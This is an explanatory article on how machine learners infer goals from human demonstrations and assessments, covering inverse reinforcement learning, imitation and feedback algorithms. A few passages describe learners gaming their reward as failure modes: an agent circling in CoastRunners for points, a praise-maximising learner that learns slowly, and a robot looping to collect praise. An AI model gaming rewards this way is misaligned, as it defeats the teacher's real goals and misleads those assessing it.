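# Learning what a teacher wants from demonstrations and from assessments of the learner's own behaviour

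## What is the learner trying to find out, and what can a teacher give it?

Learning from a human teacher is a family of machine learning methods for tasks whose goal is hard to write as code. The teacher can show the machine how to do the task, or watch the machine attempt it and say how well it did. Roboticists have used both methods for decades, and companies that build language models now use both on the same system.

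An engineer could program a household robot to make tea by scoring it, with a point for a full cup and a penalty for a spill. But the owner also cares how strong the tea is, whether the mug is too hot to hold, whether the kettle boils dry and whether the robot blocks a child's way through the kitchen door. The engineer would have to decide how much each of these matters relative to the others, and then define them all using quantities that the robot's sensors can measure.

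Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty with highway driving. They could drive, and they could list much of what matters (following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane), but they were not confident about how to weight these factors. In practice, they write, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Training an agent on a score that is nearly right can still produce very bad behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It circled indefinitely, collecting points, and never finished the race.

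The owner of the tea robot has two easier options. The owner can make a cup of tea while the robot watches, or let the robot make the tea and then tell it whether the tea was any good. Each option is a channel, meaning a kind of evidence from the teacher.

### Terms and notation

At each moment the robot is in some situation $s$ (kettle full, cup empty) and takes some action $a$ (switch the kettle on). A policy $\pi$ is a rule for what to do in each situation, possibly with probabilities, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance of action $a$ in situation $s$. A robot that follows a policy produces a trajectory $\xi$, which is a sequence of situations and actions. A reward function $R$ assigns numbers to behaviour and so represents a goal. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*,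 use, each step of a trajectory gets a number, and the return $G$ adds them up:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A demonstration is an example of acceptable behaviour that the teacher produces. An attempt is a piece of behaviour that the learner produces. An assessment is the teacher's evaluation of one or more attempts, such as "good", a button press or a mark out of ten. A comparison is an assessment that picks the better of two attempts, and $\xi_1 \succ \xi_2$ means the teacher preferred $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$.

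Demonstrations and assessments make different demands on the teacher. To demonstrate a task, the owner has to be able to do it in a way that the robot can adapt to its own body. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this is a problem for a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily produce it. In their experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The drawback is that the teacher can only assess what the learner has already tried. For example, if a robot has never managed to fill the kettle, its owner can't assess the tea it makes.

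Researchers developed the two channels largely apart. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to the online forum LessWrong, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three methods for solving it. They also found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

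Assessments have a separate history. In the 2000s, several groups built learning machines that people could reward directly, often with a button. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) includes one example in its review of the field, a software agent called Cobot that lived in an online community. Another example is TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that fits a model to the human's rewards. Work on comparisons goes back to at least 2011, but it was limited to small problems until Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks in 2017.

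### Signal, inferred goal and intended specification

A signal is whatever the learner's sensors register from the teacher, such as the path of the owner's hand, a button press or the word "good". The learner computes an inferred goal, usually a reward function, from these signals. To do this, it needs a teacher model, which is an assumption about how the teacher's goal leads to demonstrations and assessments. The intended specification is what the teacher would want the learner to do if the teacher understood everything relevant to the choice. Treating the signal, the inferred goal and the intended specification as the same thing is an easy mistake that causes many problems.

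A learner can infer the wrong goal from a teacher's behaviour if its model of the teacher is wrong. In *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, Cederborg (2017) imagines a teacher who eats candy in front of the television, which predictably damages their teeth. A learner that assumes the teacher pursues a goal almost perfectly, with a little random error, could conclude that damaged teeth are the goal and look for a faster way to damage them. More observations of the same behaviour would not correct the mistake, because the error is in the teacher model.

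Praise has the same problem. Suppose a teacher gives more praise than blame during training and stops once the learner has mastered the task. A learner that maximises praise then does best by learning slowly. Cederborg suggests asking how the designer would react to such a learner. Most designers would call it a failure, which means they wanted something other than praise and praise was only evidence of it. A designer who called it a success really did want a learner that maximises praise.

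The gap between the inferred goal and the intended specification is harder to detect, because it can remain even when the learner interprets every signal correctly. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe an owner who is very happy with a flat after a robot has cleaned it, but who doesn't know that the noise disturbed the neighbours and would dislike the cleaning strategy if told. The robot is right to infer that the owner likes the result. More approval would not reveal the problem, because the owner will keep approving until somebody complains.

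For this reason Cederborg and Oudeyer define success by the teacher's informed preferences, meaning what an imagined, better-informed version of the teacher would think best for the actual teacher. This version understands all the facts, concepts, consequences and strategies, including strategies nobody has thought of, that the actual teacher does not know or understand but would consider relevant to the learner's choice on becoming aware of them.

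What is relevant depends on the teacher's standards. If a robot sweeps dust under the rug, the dust matters to an owner who wants a clean flat, but it may not matter to one who wants the flat to look clean before guests arrive.

The phrase "for the actual teacher" changes the answer in some cases. In an example from the same paper, Steve buys an expensive security robot because he expects Bill to break in and wants him on film. A masked intruder arrives who is clearly much taller than Bill. An informed Steve would already know that this is someone else, so for himself he would only want the robot to hide so that nobody steals it. The actual Steve doesn't know, and if he has no other way of finding out, it may be best for him if the robot comes forward and films.

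Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that nobody can measure success on this definition. They argue that a simpler criterion only moves the difficulty to deciding when that criterion is suitable. For example, a robot built to minimise dust scores perfectly if it burns the building down. Their argument seems right, but researchers still need something to measure, so they commonly choose a reward function, hide it from the learner and check how well the learner does on it. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games and simulated robots. Such a test can reveal a gap between the signal and the inferred goal, but not a case like the neighbours, because the hidden reward function is correct by construction.

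Informed preferences are only one candidate for what an AI system should aim at. Gabriel distinguishes them from instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour suggests they prefer), interests and values. The choice of learning method partly determines which of these the system aims at. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) associates ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove the teacher's cognitive biases with informed preferences. One advantage of revealed preferences is that the learner can observe the behaviour behind them. But people choose things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less, as Gabriel notes.

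Gabriel has two reservations about informed preferences as well. The first is that the learner has to correct the preferences it observes, and it cannot work out how to do so from observation alone. The second is that a fully informed person may still want to do harm. For example, an owner who understands everything may still want the robot to put something nasty in a guest's tea. The intended specification has the same limit, because it describes what one teacher wants, and that does not settle whether a robot ought to do it.

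*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences should not be the target. On this view, people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those. But the robot receives the same signal whether its owner presses "bad" because the mug was the wrong colour or because the robot left boiling water within a child's reach. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on assessments, because the method treats surface preferences and deep moral commitments alike.

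### Identifying the goal or acting acceptably

A designer can ask the learner to work out the teacher's reward function, or only to behave well enough by the teacher's standards. The second aim is often much easier.

Skalse and colleagues give a general condition for when the data are good enough. Let $f(R)$ stand for all the data that a teacher with reward function $R$ would ever produce, and let $g(R)$ stand for what the designer needs from it, such as an optimal policy. If $R^*$ is the true reward function, the learner may end up with any $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. The set of such reward functions is the ambiguity of the channel. The ambiguity is harmless if $f(R') = f(R^*)$ implies $g(R') = g(R^*)$. For instance, if one reward function is double the other, the same policies are optimal for both, so a tea robot that needs only an optimal policy doesn't need to know which reward function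 is correct.

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can match its teacher without finding the reward function. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi$ might record heat, strength and spills, and $w$ holds the unknown weights. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ produces on average. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then

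$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \varepsilon \le \varepsilon$$

for every set of weights of length at most 1. In other words, if the robot's tea is as hot and as strong as the owner's, and it spills as seldom, then it does about as well as the owner however the owner weighs these things. The guarantee depends on the list of features. When the true reward includes something that the features cannot express, the possible loss grows with the size of the missing part, and noise through the neighbours' wall is just the sort of thing a list leaves out.

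A learner can also match the teacher's results without copying the teacher. There are many ways to make a good cup of tea, and the robot needs only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this for questions with many correct answers, where the learner sees one correct answer to each training question. The usual approach is to fit a model that makes the demonstrator's answers as likely as possible. They prove that this can fail when the learner knows only that the true reward function is on some finite list. Their method succeeds, and with an optimal demonstrator it needs on the order of $\log N / \varepsilon$ demonstrations, where $N$ is the length of the list and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerable shortfall. This number grows slowly with the length of the list, since $\log N$ is only about 14 for a million candidates.

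Imperfect demonstrators make the contrast sharper. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers, such as tea with milk and tea with lemon. Only one is right, and the demonstrator picks it with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$. A learner that must give a single answer needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to detect this small bias. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time and the learner needs roughly 10,000 examples. If the learner may serve both cups and the owner judges only the better one, it gets a perfect score with no examples, but it still doesn't know which cup the owner wanted. More generally, the paper proves that allowing two or more answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations needed from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order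 $1/\varepsilon$.

A robot that can serve only one cup can still hedge against being wrong about what its owner wants. According to LessWrong's summary, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent keep a pool of possible utility functions, give each a probability, and choose actions by their weighted average utility. Suppose the tea robot gives probability 0.6 to an owner who likes milk and 0.4 to an owner who is allergic to it. Adding milk is worth 1 for the first owner and −5 for the second, so on average it is worth −1.4. Leaving the milk in a jug beside the cup might be worth 0.8 for either owner, so the robot should do that even though it doesn't know which owner it has.

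There are still good reasons to learn the goal itself. A learner that aims only to match its teacher has no reason to do better. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a demonstrator who throws a basketball at a hoop and usually misses. A learner that understands the goal and can score should not miss on purpose. A reward function also remains useful to a different agent, even one whose surroundings include some situations the demonstrator never faced, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes.

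How much this matters depends on how different the learner's later conditions are from those in which it learned. Suppose the owner always boils exactly one cup of water. The owner may want to save time or to save electricity. With a single kettle, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the robot can make acceptable tea without knowing which is right. In a kitchen with a second kettle that is faster but uses more power, the robot needs to know the owner's goal to choose the right kettle.

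## What does a demonstration reveal, and what does it leave open?

A learner that watches the owner use a single kettle for a hundred more mornings still can't tell whether the owner is saving time or electricity. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of uncertainty precise. The learner assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour scores well under some reward function, and works out which reward functions fit that behaviour.

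### From behaviour to reward functions

Suppose the kettle has just boiled. The owner waits a minute and then pours. From its model of the kitchen, the robot knows that the owner could also have poured at once or walked away without tea. Let $x$ be the reward for tea made with boiling water and $y$ the reward for tea made with slightly cooler water, and let no tea be worth 0. With a discount of 0.9 per minute, pouring at once is worth $x$ and waiting is worth $0.9y$. If the owner chose optimally, waiting was at least as good as either alternative:

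$$0.9y \ge x \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9y \ge 0$$

These inequalities rule out an owner who enjoys both kinds of tea equally, because that owner would not have waited. They allow both an owner who slightly prefers cooler water ($x = 0.8$, $y = 1$) and one who can't stand tea made with boiling water ($x = -5$, $y = 1$).

A longer task only adds more inequalities. Let $Q_R(s, a)$ be the return that the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on as usual. Ng and Russell proved that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when

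$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a)$$

for every situation $s$ and every action $a$. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that these conditions are linear in the rewards. If the number of situations is finite, a computer can therefore search the solutions with linear programming, a standard method. The learner does have to know what each action would have led to, including the actions that the demonstrator never took.

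### A reward of zero explains everything

Both tea inequalities hold if $x$ and $y$ are 0, since an owner who cares about nothing would lose nothing by waiting before pouring. More generally, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh show that no number of further demonstrations, in any number of environments, can rule it out.

Ng and Russell addressed this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by picking the reward function that best separates the observed policy from other policies. In the tea example, suppose $x$ and $y$ must lie between −1 and 1, and the robot maximises the lead of waiting over the next-best option. It gets $y = 1$ and some $x$ no higher than 0, and therefore concludes that tea made with boiling water is no better than no tea. The owner may like that tea nearly as much as tea made after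 waiting, so the rule gives a usable answer by adding an assumption that the demonstration did not contain.

Examples of bad behaviour can also help the learner choose a reward function. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) chooses the one that scores the expert's behaviour furthest above some worse behaviour, such as random actions. In its experiments, a small number of poor trajectories was enough. But the learner needs to know that these trajectories are poor, and it can't learn that from the expert's demonstrations.

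Ruling out a reward of zero still leaves many possible reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a test in a small artificial world with ten situations and five actions. The learner knew the demonstrator's complete policy and exactly how the world worked, so it did not lack data. It found a reward function that led to almost the same policy as the true one, but the rewards were wrong.

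Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no choices in any environment, and Amin and Singh show that adding the same amount to the reward for every situation doesn't either. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same choices in the kitchen where the robot watched but different choices in another kitchen. A learner can reduce this ambiguity by watching the demonstrator in more than one environment. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to design the environments needs only a small number of them, which grows logarithmically. For the owner who boils one cup, adding the faster kettle would be enough, because the owner's choice between the two kettles would reveal the goal. This works as long as the owner also acts optimally with the new kettle, but most robots can't change their environment in this way.

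### Gaps in the tea demonstrations

The inequalities above assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation. A real learner sees some trajectories, which cover only the situations that came up. Amin and Singh handle this by accepting every reward function for which the observed behaviour is part of some optimal policy. If the owner never had sour milk in the house, the robot can't learn from the demonstrations whether to serve it. If the owner could have used sour milk and didn't, the robot learns that sour milk is no better than what the owner chose, but not whether it is slightly worse or dangerous.

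Clumsy demonstrations cause a different difficulty. Suppose the owner pours carefully four times and on the fifth tilts the kettle too far and floods the saucer. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour has to conclude that both ways of pouring are equally good, since the owner chose each of them in the same situation. To avoid this, researchers often assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational:

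$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. The choice is random at $\beta = 0$ and approaches perfect as $\beta$ grows. If the owner pours carefully four times and spills once, the best fit makes a careful pour four times as likely as a spill, so $\beta$ times the difference in value is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The robot correctly infers that the owner prefers not to spill, but it can't separate $\beta$ from the difference in value. The same record could come from a steady-handed owner who hardly minds a wet saucer or a shaky one who minds very much.

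In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a related probabilistic method for noisy, imperfect driving data. It can also infer a driver's destination from part of a route. The same kind of inference can work when a demonstration fails. If an owner stretches towards the tin on the top shelf and gives up, the learner can still tell which tin they wanted, provided it attributes the failure to the owner's limited reach. This approach does not help when a demonstrator errs in the same direction every time, because the model assumes that serious mistakes are rare.

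Habits are harder still, and extra data can make things worse. Suppose the owner has two mugs and takes the blue one every morning because it sits at the front of the shelf. Under the Boltzmann model, an owner who did not care which mug they used would take the blue one half the time, so the chance of their taking it ten mornings in a row is about one in a thousand. A robot that ignores where the mugs sit will therefore become confident that the tea has to be in a blue mug. It could avoid this mistake if its model included the small effort of reaching past the front mug, but someone has to think of such details in advance for every habit.

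### Copying the actions instead

A learner can copy what the demonstrator does without using a reward function. In this approach, known as behavioural cloning, the learner uses the demonstrations to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each situation. It needs no model of the kitchen or of what the owner wants.

The trouble is that the learner's own actions decide which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can then compound. Suppose the robot errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations like those in the demonstrations. One error, such as setting the cup down off-centre, takes it somewhere the owner never was. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. If the task has $T$ steps, an error at step $t$ spoils $T - t + 1$ of them, so the expected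 number of mistakes can be as high as about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon \, (T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon \, T(T+1)}{2}$$

The expected number of mistakes in the worst case grows with the square of the task's length. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the robot could make about 1.3 mistakes on average in a task of 50 steps and about 5 in a task of 100, compared with 0.05 and 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound. A robot that can nudge the cup back and carry on will do far better than the worst case, but the demonstrations won't teach it this if the owner always puts the cup in the right place.

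Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds, with control passing gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one. They tested this on two video games, using a human expert for the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program for Mario Bros. DAgger (2011) simplified the procedure. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. The learner adds these answers to its data, retrains and repeats, so it gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the task's length, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake with few further mistakes. This condition fails when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a mug.

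DAgger requires more of the teacher than a demonstration does. The owner has to say what to do with a cup half full of cold water and two teabags, a situation they would never have got into. The answer is still an example of good behaviour rather than a mark for the robot's attempt, but the learner now partly determines which examples it gets. A learner with a reward function can also plan a route back from an unfamiliar situation, but only if the reward function is right about that situation, which the demonstrations may not have covered.

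### Doing a task and showing it

So far the owner has just been making tea while the robot watched. An owner who is trying to teach will behave differently, and the robot can learn from that difference.

*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which people had to teach someone the boundary of a rectangle by marking points as inside or outside it. They put the points near the corners rather than scattering them at random, and two well-placed points can be enough to fix the whole rectangle. Learners did better with these points only if they knew that a teacher had chosen them, and those who believed the same kind of points were random did worse.

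The same reasoning works in one dimension. Suppose the owner accepts tea that has steeped for 3 to 5 minutes, and the robot initially considers ranges of 3 to 5, 2 to 6 and 1 to 7 minutes equally likely. It sees two acceptable cups, one steeped for 3 minutes and one for 5. If the owner picked whole minutes at random from the acceptable range, the chance of this pair is proportional to 1/9, 1/25 and 1/49 respectively, so the robot should give the correct range a probability of about 65%. If the owner was teaching and always shows the two ends of the range, the same two cups fit only 3 to 5 minutes.

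In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank apply this to actions. Bob presses two buttons on a box at once and a light comes on. The first button alone might have turned it on, or the second alone, or both might be necessary. If Bob pressed at random, all three explanations are equally likely. If he knows the box and wants light, "both are necessary" becomes more likely, because if one button were enough, he would sometimes have pressed only that one. If he is teaching, it is the only explanation left, because a teacher who knew that one button was enough would have pressed only that one. Omissions work similarly. When an owner makes tea without honey, this doesn't show whether honey is acceptable. But if they are teaching every way they like their tea and never use honey, they probably don't want it.

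Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people demonstrate differently when they teach. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group got a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other got a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first could also mean that they were heading for a different goal. The teaching group chose the less ambiguous route more often, on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

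In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid on which some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. People who were just doing the task took an efficient route, which often revealed nothing about the colours it avoided. People who were teaching went out of their way to step on several safe colours, and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the rewards better from the teaching paths, even though it assumed the demonstrator was only doing the task.

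An owner who teaches this way could solve the mug problem by making one cup in the blue mug and the next in the red. In a paper on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues add that people pause, repeat and exaggerate to convey something about an action, which can help an observer tell essential steps from incidental ones.

A learner can gain more from examples by modelling the teacher's intention. Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". Many paired a string that fits the rule, such as 12345, with a near miss, such as 1234. Ouyang and Frank then compared a program that assumed the examples were random with one that assumed a helpful teacher had chosen them. Each program had to choose between three candidate rules. Under some settings the first program's accuracy was 0.25 and the second's was 0.8, and the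 second never did worse than the first. Because the programs had so few rules to choose from, the result is better evidence that the approach can help than of how much it helps. The people also labelled 6.6% of their examples wrongly, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more damage to a learner that assumes the examples are helpful.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, found a similar benefit with simulated robots that stack blocks. Their teacher learned to give demonstrations that point clearly to one goal, and their learner practised inferring goals from its own behaviour. This pair learned faster than a standard teacher and learner, especially when there were few demonstrations. But the teacher also told the learner whether it had guessed the goal correctly, so the result does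 not show what demonstrations can do alone.

### How well can a learner act on demonstrations alone?

The strongest argument for relying on demonstrations comes from Joshi and colleagues, who study questions with many correct answers. They assume nothing about the goal except that the true reward function, which scores each answer between 0 and 1, is one of $N$ known candidates. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. This is a weaker assumption than the usual one, that the demonstrator follows one of a limited set of known policies. The tea robot, for example, doesn't have to model its owner's quirks in choosing between acceptable drinks.

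A robot that maximises the likelihood of its owner's demonstrations can fail to learn what the owner wants. Suppose there are two candidate standards for serving tea to guests. The strict one requires milk, and the lenient one allows milk or lemon. The strict standard is true, so the owner always serves milk, which fits both standards. The robot will serve milk to guests it has already seen, but for a new guest it may follow the lenient standard and serve lemon. More demonstrations don't help if most guests are new, because examples of acceptable behaviour never show that something is unacceptable.

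One fix is to consider only one policy per standard, the one that picks evenly among the drinks the standard accepts, but this fails when the owner doesn't pick evenly. Suppose the true standard accepts 11 drinks, a false one accepts 10, and the only drink on both lists is tea with milk. If the owner always serves tea with milk, the false standard fits the demonstrations better, since it gives that drink a probability of 1/10 rather than 1/11. The robot then picks evenly from the wrong list and serves something acceptable only 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

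Joshi and colleagues use a voting method instead. In the simplest version, where every answer is either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right, it works like this:

1. Each candidate standard starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the learner gives the answer with the largest total weight of standards that accept it.
3. The learner then sees the demonstrator's answer, and sets the weight of every standard that rejects this answer to 0.
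4. It doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects its own.

Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right, but the method still makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never rises above $N$. The weight of the true standard doubles with each mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which can't exceed $N$. With a million candidates, that allows at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling in step 4, the learner could make a number of mistakes proportional to $N$.

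For a fixed set of $m$ demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, the paper proves that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner falls short of the best possible score by no more than

$$\frac{16 \log N + 12 \log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 5,300 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 5 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which matters, for example, for mathematical problems that have millions of differently worded correct solutions. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner can still come close to the demonstrator's score, but it needs more demonstrations.

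The learner does well without identifying the goal because the guarantee covers every candidate standard that fits the demonstrations, including the true one. In the milk and lemon example, both standards accept milk, so milk gets all the votes. The robot serves every guest correctly but never finds out whether lemon would have been acceptable. Joshi and colleagues note that it may be impossible to recover a good reward function from demonstrations alone, even when it is possible to act well.

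They acknowledge that a simple implementation can be impractical, because it keeps a weight for each candidate. A reward model with 1,000 adjustable parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32000}$ versions, so the number of demonstrations would be manageable but no computer could store the weights. The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same source as the training questions, and the true standard to be among the candidates. If the robot moves to a house where the milk has run out, the strict and lenient standards differ on whether to serve lemon, and all the owner's cups of milky tea fit both.

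## What does a teacher's assessment of an attempt mean?

If the robot serves lemon tea and the owner says "good", that can rule out the strict standard. But the robot has to interpret "good" too. It might mean that the owner enjoyed the tea, that serving it will work out well in the end, that serving it was the right thing to do, or only that the tea was better than what the robot usually serves. Researchers have built a learning algorithm on each of these readings, and these algorithms can learn different behaviour from the same assessments.

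Below, $h$ is the assessment written as a number, such as +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much a single assessment changes the learner.

### A reward to add up

The simplest approach is to feed the assessments to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as its rewards. One standard algorithm is Q-learning, which Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) describe in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. When action $a$ takes the learner from $s$ to $s'$, it makes this update:

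$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term with the maximum carries later rewards back to the actions that lead to them, so a learner can come to value filling the kettle even though doing so isn't rewarding in itself. The same term causes problems when the rewards are human assessments.

Suppose the robot has to carry a cup from the counter to the table in three steps and then put it down, which ends the task. The owner gives +1 for each step towards the table and −1 if the robot then takes the cup straight back to the counter in one move. Each lap therefore earns a total of 2, and the robot can always do another. Putting the cup down earns +1 once, and then the assessments stop. A robot that maximises the total will circle for ever. Even with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, circling is worth about 5.8 at the start, while delivering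 the cup is worth about 3.4. The owner would have to give more than 4.2 for putting the cup down to make delivery worth more than circling.

This pattern is called a positive reward cycle. The owner can break it by punishing the return trip harder, or by giving praise only when the cup is on the table. But Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that this is demanding for a teacher, who has to foresee every loop and offset every reward for a useful step with punishments elsewhere. They also consider a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If praise is all she wants, she has no reason to share once he leaves the room, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep sharing without him.

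### The long-run value of an action

Knox and Stone's TAMER, published in 2009, leaves the later rewards out of the calculation. It assumes that the teacher has already thought about the consequences, so the assessment reflects how good the action is in the long run. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, accordingly describe TAMER as equivalent to learning the best achievable action values directly from the teacher's feedback. The learner fits an estimate $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to the assessments, which in its simplest form means

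$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha \left[ h - \hat{H}(s,a) \right]$$

It then picks the action with the highest estimate. When the tea robot reaches the table, its estimate is close to +1 for putting the cup down and −1 for turning back, so it puts the cup down.

TAMER has a different weakness. Its estimate of how the trainer would assess an action moves towards the latest assessment, so mild praise can lower it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which the system added together, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot stayed, and the trainer rewarded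 it once. That single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the estimate for staying, and the robot drove forward.

For example, suppose the estimate is 4 for staying and 3 for driving. If the trainer gives a single reward of 1 as encouragement for staying, an update with $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the estimate for staying to 2.5, so driving now has the higher estimate.

### A label for the right action

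Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats "good" as a label meaning that the action was right. The strength of the praise doesn't matter, but the learner allows for mistakes by the teacher. Let $C$ be the probability that any one label is correct. Suppose an action has received $p$ approvals and $n$ disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of that record is proportional to $C^p (1-C)^n$, and if it is wrong, to $(1-C)^p C^n$. A learner that starts out undecided and treats the labels as independent can apply Bayes' rule, and the result depends only on the difference $d = p - n$:

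$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

If the owner is right 90% of the time and has approved of lemon tea two more times than they have disapproved of it, then $C = 0.9$ and $d = 2$, and the probability is $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988. The result is the same for two approvals and no disapprovals as for twelve approvals and ten disapprovals. If $C = 0.5$, the labels give no information and the probability stays at one half.

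The formula assumes that the assessments are independent, and it can be far too confident when they aren't. If the owner who doesn't know about the noisy cleaning approved it five times, they would be making the same mistake each time, but the formula would give a probability of 0.99998 that the cleaning method is right.

### Better or worse than usual

The three readings so far assume that an action deserves the same assessment whenever it occurs in the same situation. MacGlashan and colleagues dropped this assumption in their own algorithm, COACH (short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats the assessment as the action's advantage over the learner's current policy $\pi$:

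$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return as before, but for the learner's own policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the learner follows that policy from its first action.

Suppose a careful pour is worth 10, a hasty one 6 and a flooded saucer 0. For a robot that nearly always floods the saucer, a hasty pour has an advantage of about +6 over its usual behaviour. Once the robot has learned to pour carefully, a hasty pour has an advantage of about −4, and a careful pour one of about 0 because it is now routine. An owner who assesses in this way will praise the hasty pour at first and criticise it later, which will seem inconsistent to a learner that expects fixed labels.

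COACH uses each assessment to adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, h \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes the action more common, criticism makes it rarer, and silence changes nothing. Even faint praise for staying still makes the learner more likely to stay still, so COACH avoids TAMER's mistake with the ball.

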